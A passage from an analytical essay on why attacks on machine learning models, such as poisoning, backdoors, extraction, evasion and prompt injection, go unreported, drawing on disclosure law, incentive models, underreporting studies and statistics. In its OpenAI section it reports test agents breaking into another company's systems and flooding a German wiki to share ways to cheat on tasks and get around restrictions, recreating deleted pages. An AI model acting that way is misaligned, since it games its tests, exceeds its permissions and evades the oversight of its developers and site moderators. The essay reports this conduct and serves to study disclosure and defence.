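The Supreme Court later narrowed part of the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, someone who pays for a chatbot and jailbreaks it has probably not exceeded his authorised access, even if he violates the terms of use. But the court expressly left open whether a contract can limit access or whether only technical barriers, such as passwords,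 can.

Some attacks are easier to classify. Using stolen API keys to query a model, as Anthropic says some resellers of access to Claude did, is close to logging in with a stolen password. A prompt injection that makes an assistant hand over private emails also resembles ordinary hacking, because the attacker obtains data he had no right to see. The hardest attack to classify is probably poisoning through public web pages, because the attacker changes only a page he is allowed to edit, and the developer chooses to copy it and train on it.

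Musser and colleagues advised against a new law on "AI hacking" because it could easily cover too much and most malicious attacks are probably already illegal. Their advice is reasonable for punishment, but it doesn't settle when companies must report an attack. A court ruling on the anti-hacking law wouldn't settle what "unauthorized" means in SB 53 or the SEC's rule, and a company that wants to avoid reporting can exploit the uncertainty. Legislators could avoid this problem by defining a reportable event by what happened to the model, such as a deliberate change to its behaviour, rather than by whether the attacker had permission to send the input. The operator would still have to show that the change was deliberate, which is often difficult.

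### Should the duties be wider?

The best argument for wider reporting duties is that laws triggered by harm require reports too late. Many companies build on models that somebody else trained. If one of them finds a backdoor in a popular model before anyone has exploited the backdoor, these laws don't require it to warn the others. The first mandatory report may then come after the first injury, when the attacker has had months to use the same backdoor elsewhere.

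In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz collected views from a business school after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The incident was an attack by AI systems rather than on a model, but it raises similar questions about disclosure. Chris Parker, a professor at the school, compares the problem to product recalls. Companies sometimes find defects that neither customers nor regulators could see from outside, so the rules have to reward them for coming forward and punish them if they don't. The comparison fits a backdoored model quite well, although fixing the model may require retraining it, whereas a carmaker can replace a faulty part.

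One objection to wider duties is that they would produce too many reports. The anti-phishing company described earlier received roughly 200 evasive pages in one month, so reporting every attempt would have meant about seven reports a day from a single detector. If companies also had to report unconfirmed alarms, the service with ten attacks among ten million daily queries would send 10,000 reports a day, nearly all of them false alarms. Even the narrower FRONTIER Act may require many reports. In the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, a non-lawyer interprets the act's "loss of control" as including any model that breaks out of its test environment. A regulator who receives mostly trivial reports will probably stop reading them carefully.

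This is a good argument against reporting every attempt, but not against reporting confirmed attacks that changed a deployed model or copied its weights. Those should be far less common, and each report is useful to other companies.

Cost is a smaller problem. CISA estimated in 2024 that its proposed rule for critical infrastructure would cost companies and the government $2.6 billion over 11 years and lead to about 210,000 reports, or roughly $12,000 per report. That matters much more to a small firm with a chatbot than to a frontier developer. The form can be short. California and New York ask for the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, and developers can amend the report later. Most of the cost probably comes from investigation and legal fees. A short deadline can also force a company to report before it knows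 whether the incident was an attack or a fault.

The most serious objection seems to be that reporting duties can discourage companies from looking for compromised models. Timothy Laseter warns that companies may hide weaknesses if they fear that a report will automatically lead to punishment or a shutdown. A company can also avoid reporting without hiding anything. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and a developer that never checks its models for backdoors may never know that much. Protecting companies that report in good faith would help, but it wouldn't give them a reason to search, so the law would also have to require tests or usable logs.

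Companies cannot report attacks that nobody noticed. In the invented example from the beginning, someone recognised 25 of the 500 attacks, and 5 became public. A law that covered every attack on a model, and that every company obeyed, would raise the number of reports from 5 to 25 and leave the other 475 unknown. If the reports were confidential, as they are under most of the laws above, a regulator would learn of all 25, but the public might still hear of only 5.

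## Why do victims who know of an attack keep quiet?

When no law requires a company to report an attack on its model, it often has more to lose by disclosing the attack than by staying silent, because the harm from disclosure falls on the company while most of the benefit goes to others. There is fairly good evidence that listed companies hid some of their worst cyber-attacks, and attacks on models are probably easier to hide.

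### What the company compares

A company that discloses an attack may lose customers, face lawsuits, attract regulators' attention and give other attackers ideas. If it keeps quiet and somebody exposes the attack, it faces the same consequences plus an extra penalty for hiding it, such as a fine or a worse position in court.

Write C for the cost of speaking, P for the extra penalty, and e for the chance that the attack comes out anyway. Silence then costs e × (C + P) on average, so it is the cheaper choice when

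e < C ÷ (C + P).

Suppose a bank discovers that criminals have poisoned its fraud filter, that speaking would cost it $2 million, and that the penalty for hiding the attack would be another $2 million. Silence is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below 50%. If the chance is 10%, silence costs $400,000 on average, and the penalty would have to rise to $18 million before speaking cost no more than silence. (These numbers are invented.)

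Outsiders often find out about ordinary data thefts. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) gives two examples. The retailer Target confirmed the theft of 40 million customers' card details only after customers and card companies had revealed it. LinkedIn acknowledged a theft of passwords after the hackers posted them online to get help cracking them.

Attacks on models rarely have witnesses like these. The bank's customers might notice missing money, but they wouldn't know about the filter. If a start-up copies a translation company's model, the only outsider who knows is the start-up, which has no reason to mention it. An employee is probably the most likely source of a leak, so a company that can rely on its staff may think exposure very unlikely.

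The comparison also leaves out the value of a report to others. Suppose 50 companies use the same free model and one finds a backdoor in it. Going public would cost that company $2 million and save the other 49 $100,000 each, or $4.9 million in total. But the company that reports the backdoor gets none of those savings, and some of the companies that do may be its competitors. It can replace its own copy of the model and say nothing. Economists call such benefits to others positive externalities, and companies tend to do too little of anything that produces them.

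### What companies did about ordinary cyber-attacks

Amir and colleagues studied how companies made this choice. They combined two databases to get 276 cyber-attacks on 156 US-listed companies between 2010 and 2015, and sorted the attacks by how investors learned of them. They then measured how each company's share price moved relative to the market once the attack was known.

| How the attack became known | Attacks | Average price change after 3 trading days | Average price change after 30 trading days |
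|---|---|---|---|
| *Disclosed*: the company announced it no later than outsiders discovered it | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| *Withheld*: the company knew for at least two days and said nothing, and then outsiders discovered it | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| *Immaterial*: outsiders discovered it, and the company called the damage insignificant or didn't respond | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

After 30 trading days, the withheld attacks had cost shareholders about five times as much as the disclosed ones. This suggests that companies announced mild attacks and hid severe ones. Two other measures support this, though less clearly. Withheld attacks scored 4.92 on a ten-point index of severity, against 4.32 for disclosed ones. The companies' own estimates put the damage at 1.8% of their market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, but only 32 companies in these two groups gave an estimate.

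The researchers explain this pattern with a model by the economist Ronald Dye. Investors who hear nothing from a company can't tell whether it has had no attack or is hiding one, so they mark down its shares slightly, by q × M, where q is the chance that it is hiding an attack and M is the average loss from a hidden attack. A manager who knows the real loss, L, will disclose the attack if L is smaller than this markdown and hide it if L is larger, because that keeps the share price higher.

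The model also makes it possible to estimate how suspicious investors must be before a manager speaks:

1. The largest loss that a manager will still disclose is T = q × M, so q = T ÷ M.
2. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and T, their average is half of T. The average was 0.72%, so T is 1.44%.
3. The average loss from withheld attacks that came to light was 3.56%, which serves as an estimate of M.
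4. This gives q = 1.44 ÷ 3.56, or about 40%.

On this estimate, managers announce an attack only when investors already think there is at least a 40% chance that the company is hiding one. Investors would rarely be that suspicious without a specific reason.

The 40% figure is much less certain than the general pattern. Without assuming that losses are evenly spread, Amir and colleagues can say only that the threshold is at least 20%. If they use the companies' own damage estimates instead of share prices, it rises to 69%. The 0.72% fall after disclosed attacks is also statistically indistinguishable from zero, so any calculation based on it is shaky.

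The study is also limited to withheld attacks that eventually came out. If one in ten did, companies hid about 470 attacks, not 47. The ones that came out may also have been unusually severe, since a theft from millions of people has more potential witnesses. The result held when the researchers corrected for differences between industries in how often attacks become known, but this can't correct for differences between attacks within an industry.

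It is also unclear whether the shares fell because of the attack or because the company had hidden it. In one test that controlled for reported damage, companies that had kept quiet lost a further 2.3% in the first few days. In another, which used differences between state laws to isolate the effect of silence, the estimated effect was positive over the short period and negative over the long one. Amir and colleagues conclude that silence itself did not hurt the share price, but the change in sign suggests that the data can't settle the question. If investors don't punish silence, any extra penalty for it has to come from courts, regulators or customers.

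### Who hides attacks, and why

Companies that hid attacks had fewer financial analysts following them (10 on average, compared with 14 for those that disclosed) and more past weaknesses in their financial controls. Both differences fit the idea that companies keep quiet when they don't expect to be caught.

Managers' personal interests also seem to matter. Companies whose top executives held more of their wealth in the company's shares and options withheld 33% of the attacks, compared with 23% at the others. In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading around withheld attacks. Managers were less likely to trade on the information where state law clearly required them to report.

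Some evidence suggests that such laws also lead companies to disclose attacks. Companies incorporated in states that required them to notify the attorney general of certain breaches withheld 12% of attacks, while those in other states withheld 19%. But the 12% figure is based on only 51 attacks, so a few cases could have produced the difference.

The companies usually claimed that the attack was too small to matter. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary for lawyers, says the real reason is probably fear of lawsuits, which follow a disclosed attack almost automatically. But its data complicate this. High-tech companies, which it treats as especially likely to be sued, made up 22% of the disclosed cases and only 9% of the withheld ones. One possible explanation is that companies are sued no matter who reveals the attack, so the threat of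 a lawsuit is a reason to keep quiet only if a company expects the attack to stay secret. Another, which the summary acknowledges, is that high-tech companies may find and fix attacks sooner.

Disclosing an attack may cost a company less than its managers fear. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that shares fell when a company disclosed its first hack, but the reaction was short-lived. However, if companies choose to disclose mainly mild attacks, the average cost of disclosure is a poor guide to the cost of disclosing a severe one.

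These results apply only loosely to attacks on models. The attacks studied took place before the SEC's four-day reporting rule, and 206 of the 276 involved confidential data. Only 8 damaged the reliability of a database or website, which is the closest equivalent to poisoning a model. A company with a poisoned model would have fewer outsiders to worry about than one that had lost its customers' card details. If anything, this suggests that silence is more common for attacks on models, but nobody has done a comparable study of them.

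### Two cases at OpenAI

Two episodes at OpenAI show how an AI company decides whether to disclose an incident. The first was an attack on the company, and in the second OpenAI's own models did the damage. Since neither was an attack on a model, they are evidence only of how the company handles disclosure.

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum. According to Carrier Management (2024), the hacker didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but the public didn't find out until July 2024, when two people familiar with the incident told the *New York Times*.

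Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* reports that OpenAI's executives decided not to disclose the breach publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't inform law enforcement either. In this reasoning, they considered the people OpenAI had obligations to, but not others who could have used a warning. A rival AI company would probably have wanted to know that somebody was breaking into internal forums to steal designs.

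The second case began in May 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing started posting on DseWiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says the site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents made more than 15,000. They used the pages to share ways to cheat on their test tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, agents created backup pages.

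Outside researchers found the pages in late August, and on 4 September Reuters published Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and some said that legal advisers and others had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public.

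OpenAI explained that this was a case of misalignment, meaning a model had acted against its developers' intentions, and that it resembled cases the company had already described. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour when it doesn't amount to a conventional security breach. That is true, but classifying the incident as misalignment also made it easier to keep quiet. An attack on a model can go unreported in the same way, since a company can treat a poisoned model's strange answers as a quality problem.

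The episode also shows that companies may tell different audiences different things. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki, though the Commission wouldn't say when. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of the members said OpenAI had refused to answer. If the Commission received the incident report before the Reuters story, a regulator knew about the episode before the public did.

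OpenAI then changed its policy. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of earlier incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, it admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report. Any employee can now flag a case and ask for it to be made public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets as six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which are likely to include the most serious ones, have no fixed timetable.

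On 25 September OpenAI said that it had notified dozens of organisations about potentially harmful activity by its models. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI will generally withhold their names when necessary to protect them, and let them decide whether to go public. This is considerate towards the victims, but it means each of them can still choose to keep quiet.

Two cases at one company can't show how AI companies behave in general, and few other AI companies get as much attention from journalists. Both cases became public because insiders talked, and the second also because anyone could read the wiki's edit history. If someone attacked a model at a small insurance company, there would probably be no insiders willing to talk and no public record to check.

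### When a company is willing to report

Even a company that wants to warn others may not know how. Bieringer and colleagues describe several obstacles in *Position*, a paper on why existing ways of reporting incidents don't suit AI.

*A report may give away secrets.* Someone who reports a flaw in ordinary software can usually show the faulty lines of code. But to let others reproduce an attack on a model, the victim may have to share the model or its data. Either could be a trade secret, and a hospital couldn't publish its patients' records.

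Bieringer and colleagues suggest finding the underlying cause and demonstrating it on a public model with different data. For example, researchers found that a certain string of text made a language model repeat sensitive training data. Other companies could test their own models for this weakness without seeing the original model. But this works only if the investigators identify the right cause, which is often difficult. An alternative is to train a second model that makes the same mistake, but nobody knows how much the copy would reveal about the original.

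*Flaws often have no clear owner.* A flaw that lets hidden text control an email assistant, for example, could be the responsibility of the company that uses the assistant, the supplier that built it, or the provider of the underlying model. Each can reasonably think that another should report it, and whoever reports it first may appear to accept the blame. The same thing happens inside companies, where the security team and the AI team may each think that an attack on a model is the other's responsibility.

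*The usual lists of vulnerabilities are poorly suited to attacks on models.* The best-known list is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which began in 1999 and gives each publicly disclosed flaw an entry. This works well for a bug in a particular program, such as a flaw listed for TensorFlow, a popular machine learning library. But evasion can affect practically any model that accepts inputs, so readers would learn little from an entry about one image classifier that can be fooled. Bieringer and colleagues argue that reports should instead record which weaknesses attackers are exploiting.

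Disclosing an ordinary vulnerability usually takes engineers, security staff, lawyers and the communications team, and it isn't practical to involve them all for every altered image or malicious prompt.

*There may be no fix.* Someone who finds a software flaw normally tells the maker privately and waits an agreed period before publishing, so that the maker can repair it. A flaw in a model may still have no repair when that period ends, and publishing it could then help attackers more than defenders. This is probably the best reason a company can give for keeping quiet. Bieringer and colleagues propose that companies collect malicious inputs and share them in batches, which would give providers time to adapt and spread the cost of preparing the data, but the batches would still help attackers if they leaked.

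### Sharing reports in confidence

A scheme that hides the victim's name lowers the cost of speaking. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE list, launched one for AI in October 2024, after working with more than 15 companies, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and CrowdStrike. As MITRE (2024) describes it, AI Incident Sharing works like this:

1. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. It can be an attack or an accident.
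2. MITRE considers the submitter's organisation for membership in a group of trusted contributors.
3. Members receive anonymised data on incidents at other organisations.

The second step is a sensible way to address the externality. A company can normally learn from others' reports without making any of its own. If it has to contribute before it can see the data, it benefits directly from reporting. The incentive is weaker than it could be, because MITRE promises only to consider an organisation for membership, and because the data are of little use until enough others have joined.

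Anonymity may also be hard to preserve. If only three companies offer a certain kind of service, a report detailed enough to be useful may reveal which of them was attacked. A company that fears this can leave out the details, but then others learn less from the report.

The reports follow a common structure adapted from STIX 2.1, an existing standard for exchanging information about cyber threats, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), the part of MITRE that built the scheme. Security teams can therefore handle the reports with tools they already have. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) planned to speed up incident sharing the following year. There seem to be no public figures on how many incidents have been submitted, so we cannot tell whether the scheme has changed companies' behaviour. Even if it works well, it will mainly inform its members, and the public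 may see little of the information.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has also worked on a common format for describing AI incidents, which would make reports easier to compare. Bieringer and colleagues examined a 29-field OECD format that draft standards for AI incidents were building on. It has fields for who was harmed and how, but none for the attacker or the attacker's ability to exploit a weakness, so a company could fill it in completely and truthfully without mentioning that somebody had attacked its model.

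### When companies want an attack to be known

Publicising some attacks can benefit the victim. Extraction is the clearest example, because it harms the company that owns the model more than its customers, and a model that rivals work hard to copy looks valuable. An announcement can also support a policy the company favours. Anthropic, for example, used its accusations against Chinese labs to argue for limits on chip exports, which doesn't make the accusations false. These benefits help explain why the public has heard so much about extraction and so little about poisoning.

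Security companies have a similar motive, since published attacks help them sell protection. They are also the main source of figures on how often companies hide attacks. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, has published surveys in which roughly half of the respondents said their organisation had kept quiet about an AI-related breach. This figure deserves little weight, because the company benefits from it and respondents may count many things other than attacks on models as AI-related breaches.

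A bank that discovers its fraud filter has approved criminals' transfers for six months has little reason to disclose it. Disclosing it would not help the bank promote a product or accuse a rival, and other criminals would learn that the filter can be fooled.

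## Is the absence of reports evidence that attacks are absent?

A lack of reports is evidence that attacks are rare only to the extent that attacks would have led to reports. A year without reports is therefore evidence that attacks everybody can see, such as vandalism of a public chatbot, were rare. It is almost no evidence about whether someone has planted a backdoor that nobody has used yet, or has queried a model to find out whether a patient's record was in the training data.

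### When silence counts

An absence of reports is evidence against attacks only to the extent that it is more likely without attacks than with them. A silent smoke alarm is good evidence that the house isn't on fire if the alarm works, but not if its battery is missing, because then it would be silent either way.

The same goes for a single attack on a model. If there was no attack, there will be no genuine report of one. If there was, the chance of no report is 1 − r, where r is the reporting probability. Silence therefore favours "no attack" over "one attack" by a factor of

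1 ÷ (1 − r).

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody attacked a certain company's model last year. If r is 0.5, a year without a report should lower that estimate to about 11%. If r is 0.01, as in the invented example at the beginning, the estimate should fall only to 19.8%.

Some people hold a stricter version of the principle and count missing evidence only when they would strongly expect to find it. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that this version can't explain the reasoning of scientists who study the distant past. They rarely expect a particular trace to survive, yet they still draw conclusions from missing ones. Brewer thinks such arguments are justified because they help researchers investigate their other assumptions. The formula above partly avoids the objection, since it treats silence as weak evidence of absence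 even when r is low. But Brewer's suggestion fits attacks well, because silence about them is useful for making people ask whether anyone would have noticed.

### How many attacks a quiet year allows

Suppose that attacks of some kind happen λ times a year on average, independently of each other, and that each becomes public with probability r. The average number of reports is then λr, and the chance of a year with no reports at all is

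exp(−λr).

The table shows this chance for different values of λ and r. The last column gives the highest λ that is still plausible after a year with no reports.

| Reporting probability r | 10 attacks a year | 100 attacks a year | 500 attacks a year | Upper bound on λ after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | 300 |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 30,000 |

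The upper bound is the attack rate λ at which a year with no reports has only a 5% chance. This happens when λr is about 3, so the bound is 3/r. If attacks were more frequent than that, there would be at least one report in more than 95% of years.

The figure of 300 attacks a year is an upper bound, not an estimate. If r = 0.01, a year without reports is consistent with 300 attacks, but it is more likely if there were none. Such a year is about 130 times as likely with 10 attacks as with 500, which is strong evidence for the lower number, but only 2.5 times as likely with 10 as with 100. Ten years without reports would lower the bound to 30 attacks a year if λ and r had stayed the same, which is implausible for any ten years in the history of machine learning.

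Some attacks on models have been publicly reported. If there are five reports in a year, the natural estimate of λ, the average number of attacks a year, is 5/r, where r is the fraction of attacks reported. That is 10 attacks if r is 0.5 and 500 if r is 0.01. Chance adds uncertainty too, because an average of anywhere between 1.6 and 11.7 reports a year could plausibly produce five. That range spans a factor of seven, while the range of r in this example spans a factor of 50. Collecting more reports would reduce only the uncertainty due to chance.

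### Where the model is too simple

Nobody knows r, and using an average of its plausible values gives far too low a bound on the number of attacks. Suppose that r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.001. The average is about 0.25, which would give a bound of 12 attacks. The correct bound is about 2,300. It depends almost entirely on the lower value, because there is an even chance that r is 0.001, and a year without reports would then be unsurprising even if there were many attacks.

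The absence of reports can also be evidence about r. If an outsider knew that there had been 100 attacks in that quiet year, he could be practically certain that r was 0.001. Without knowing the number of attacks, he can't tell whether attacks are rare or detection is poor, because the number of reports depends only on the product λr.

*Reports take time.* If a reportable attack takes three years on average to become public, only about 15% of a year's reportable attacks will be public by the end of that year. With r = 0.01, this raises the bound after a year with no reports from 300 to about 2,000. A lack of reports about last year is therefore much weaker evidence than a lack of reports about 2016, particularly for slow attacks such as poisoning.

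*Attacks come in campaigns.* Suppose the 500 attacks belong to about five campaigns of 100 attacks each. If each attack has its own 1% chance of leading to a discovery, and a single discovery exposes the whole campaign, the chance of a quiet year is about 4%, compared with 0.7% for independent attacks. If the attacks in a campaign are so similar that the victim notices either all of them or none, and the chance of noticing is 1% per campaign, the chance of a quiet year is 95%. Real campaigns probably fall between these two extremes, so an outsider who treats every attack as independent will take a quiet year as stronger evidence that attacks are absent than it is.

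*Attackers choose their methods.* Suppose that 25 of the 500 attacks use a conspicuous method with r = 0.5, and 475 use a quiet one with r = 0.001. This gives about 13 reports a year. If the 25 conspicuous attackers see others getting caught and switch to the quiet method, reports fall to one every two years, although there are as many attacks as before. This probably matters most for thieves and spies, who want to keep their access. Someone who posts a jailbreak online to impress his friends wants it to be noticed, and many spammers don't seem to care whether they are noticed.

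### Do outsiders have the access they need?

Reports reveal only λr, so learning about λ requires evidence that doesn't depend on anyone noticing an attack. One kind of evidence is whether attackers could get access to real systems, which was the main question in the 2023 survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues. They listed the access required by each of the six attacks that researchers study most, then checked how many respondents' systems gave third parties that access. The table shows the results for five of the attacks, with evasion split into two versions.

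| Attack | What the attacker needs | Systems that allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | to submit inputs and see the answers | 37.3% |
| Extraction | to submit inputs and see the answers | 35.3% |
| Evasion without the weights | to submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Poisoning | to change the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor through the training data | to change the training data and submit inputs | 4.7% |
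| Evasion with the weights | to submit inputs and read the weights | 4.1% |

A quarter of the respondents gave outsiders no access to anything. (Another quarter left at least one of the relevant questions blank.)

Even where outsiders had access, it often didn't match what researchers assume. Most papers on evasion attacks that don't use the model's weights used between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only about 5% of respondents had a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, about 16% allowed any number, and over a third allowed none. An evasion attack that needs fewer than 100 queries could work on between 29% and 44% of the systems, far more than an attack that needs more queries.

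Poisoning research had a similar problem. Of 16 papers, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, but few respondents took that share of their data from public sources; they tended to use either no public data or a lot of it. This comparison is less reassuring than it was in 2023, because later research found that 250 documents can be enough to poison a language model.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small number of exposed systems may help explain why so few incidents have come to light. This is one of the few arguments that attacks are rare rather than just unreported. It seems convincing for attacks that need the weights or direct access to the training data. It is much weaker for evasion, extraction and membership inference, because a third of all systems are potential targets, which is still a large number.

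The survey also probably understates the exposure. The researchers grouped a company's clients with its employees rather than with third parties, so the start-up that copies a translation service through a paid account may not have counted as an outsider. Respondents could report only the access they knew about. The researchers also didn't recruit people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about prompt injection.

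The survey also counts systems rather than attacks. A chatbot with a hundred million users counts once, the same as a model that predicts demand for spare parts at one factory. If attackers concentrate on a few popular systems, attacks could be common even though most companies' models are out of reach. Access didn't depend on how much respondents knew about security, so companies probably keep their systems closed for business reasons, and one that decided to sell access to its model would do so without thinking much about attacks.

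### A ranking by type of attack

The reporting probability, r, differs so much between types of attack that a single answer would be wrong for most of them. The ranking below starts with the attacks for which an absence of reports is the strongest evidence of an absence of attacks, and ends with those for which it is the weakest. Nobody has measured r for any of them, so the ranking is a judgement based on how each attack comes to light.

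| Attack | How it usually becomes public | What a quiet year shows |
|---|---|---|
| Visible sabotage | anybody can see the result | attacks of this kind are rare |
| Prompt injection | somebody traces missing data or money to a message, or finds hidden text on a web page | attacks that do obvious damage are probably not very common |
| Extraction | a large provider spots a pattern and decides to publish it | very little, except about huge campaigns against companies that like to publicise them |
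| Evasion of filters | police investigate a large fraud | almost nothing about routine attempts |
| Backdoors | somebody uses the trigger carelessly, or a scan finds it | almost nothing |
| Membership inference | the attacker tells someone | nothing |

The first row is partly true by definition, because sabotage counts as visible only if people can see it. The row is still useful, because if strangers were regularly making public chatbots post insults, as they did with Microsoft's Tay, it would be widely known.

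*Prompt injection* ranks second mainly because it often has effects outside the model. An invoice sent to a stranger may lead to a complaint, and hidden text on a public page stays there for anyone to find. Since September 2026, makers of some products also have to tell EU authorities when they learn of such an attack. But an injection that makes an assistant recommend one supplier over another may never cause a complaint, so a lack of reports is much weaker evidence against subtle manipulation than against theft.

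It is hard to judge whether the absence of reports is evidence that extraction attacks are absent. Some victims want to publicise them, but few companies have the records to recognise an extraction campaign, so a small translation company's silence is very weak evidence that it hasn't been attacked.

Inferring from a lack of reports that *evasion* is rare would have been a mistake, even though spam and fraud are familiar problems with plenty of witnesses. A search of one company's phishing queue turned up 100 possible evasions.

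Backdoors are a little easier to find than membership inference because anyone can scan a public model for them. But the victim may see no sign of either attack, and a dishonest supplier could make some backdoors undetectable.

### Do attackers have easier options?

One explanation for the lack of reports is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. Apruzzese and colleagues come closest to this view, though they think only that sophisticated attacks on models are rare. They argue that cost drives both attackers and defenders, so an attacker who can get past a model with a simple trick won't bother with a complicated one. They also note that many models are invisible to the people they monitor. For example, an intruder on a company's network may not learn whether a model has flagged him, or may learn it days later, which makes it slow and expensive to work out how to fool the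 model.

Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in 2022. Since many attacks that were more common already got past detectors, he asked, "why prioritize this one?" He thought the expensive part was building a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving the same recognisable mark on all of them, rather than computing an adversarial example.

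There is good support for this from ordinary cybercrime. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley, asks why most internet users come to no harm in a given year although nearly all of them have some weakness. The answer is that an attack on millions of people has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally open a bank account. But suppose it costs $2 to find out a dog's name, and that one name in 10,000 opens an account with $1,000 in it. The attacker then earns 10 cents for every $2 he spends. (These figures are invented.)

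Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, reach a similar conclusion by considering the cost of developing an attack. If most of that cost comes at the start, attackers should keep using the attack they have, prefer weaknesses that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new attacks. Data on two million recorded attacks fitted these predictions.

Factory equipment is a closer comparison. For nearly a decade, researchers had warned that criminals would attack the industrial controllers that companies connect to the internet, often without a password. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020), in *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, asked why the predicted mass attacks hadn't happened. There were about 100,000 such devices, and their owners rarely updated them. But they came from dozens of manufacturers and worked in different ways, so an attack on one kind would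 reach a few thousand devices at most, compared with 2.5 billion for Android phones. Attackers would also find it hard to predict what a hijacked controller would do, or to make money from it.

The economic argument predicts few attacks on custom-built models and many on popular ones. A bank builds its fraud filter for its own data, so, as with an industrial controller, an attack on it may not work anywhere else. A popular language model is more like Android. Thousands of products may use the same one, so a hidden instruction that works on one email assistant has a good chance of working on others. Dodson and colleagues also warn that the situation can change quickly if a skilled attacker releases a tool that others can use, as happened with Mirai, a program that took over hundreds of thousands of webcams and routers.

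The argument that attackers have easier options than attacking a model doesn't work for extraction. A thief can steal money without fooling a model, but someone who wants a model's abilities has to extract them, steal the weights or train a comparable model from scratch. Extraction is usually the cheapest of the three.

Relying on what security companies consider important is also somewhat circular. Berlin knew about the attacks his company had discovered. If attacks on models are harder to notice than ordinary malware, a company will detect fewer of them and give them a lower priority, which makes it even less likely to notice them.

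### Are attacks common but hidden?

The view that attacks are common but unreported is often implicit in warnings about AI security, but it is hard to find a careful published argument for it. The boldest version may be a forecast by the market research firm Gartner. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Gartner predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30% of all cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. That forecast is consistent with the public record of 2022 only if practically all of those attacks went unreported.

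In the 2020 interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues, one interviewee called ordinary software attacks a "known unknown" and attacks on the organisation's models an "unknown unknown". Only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on models. This is good evidence that the organisations would have missed many attacks, but it doesn't show that any took place.

People who argue that attacks are common often blur this distinction. If r is close to zero, a year without reports is almost equally likely whether there were no attacks or 500, so it is little evidence either way. Someone who thought 500 attacks a year was improbable should still think so after learning how poor detection is.

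Worry about an attack isn't evidence that it is common, either. When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked interviewees which attack would harm their organisation most, 10 chose poisoning and only 2 adversarial examples. The researchers thought Tay's fame might explain why poisoning came first. In the later searches and surveys, people found evasion most often.

The best evidence that attacks can be common but hidden comes from cases in which somebody looked, such as the phishing study and Anthropic's discovery of the extraction campaigns, whose traffic outsiders could not see. In both cases, attacks were far more common than the public record suggested at the time.

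But two cases don't justify the same conclusion about poisoned hospital models. They may also be unrepresentative, because companies that search their logs and find no attacks have little reason to publish the result.

### Can the evidence decide at all?

The most cautious position is that reports can't show how common attacks are. NASA takes this view of its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from people in aviation. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which proposes a registry of failures by AI agents, NASA warns that the reports can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen overall or whether there is a stable trend. If the number of reports doubles, there may be twice as many incidents, or people may be more willing to report them.

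An increase in reported attacks on models doesn't necessarily mean that attacks increased. Anthropic accused three labs of extraction in February 2026 and seven in September. The increase could mean that extraction became more common, that Anthropic got better at recognising it, or that the company became more willing to name the labs publicly.

A larger database wouldn't solve the problem. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses a collection of 7,714 "incidents" involving language models, but about 95% of the 6,639 it could classify came from public lists of software vulnerabilities. Most of the rest were news reports about harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. The collection may be useful for its purpose of ranking weaknesses, but adding another 10,000 vulnerabilities to it wouldn't show whether anybody had exploited them.

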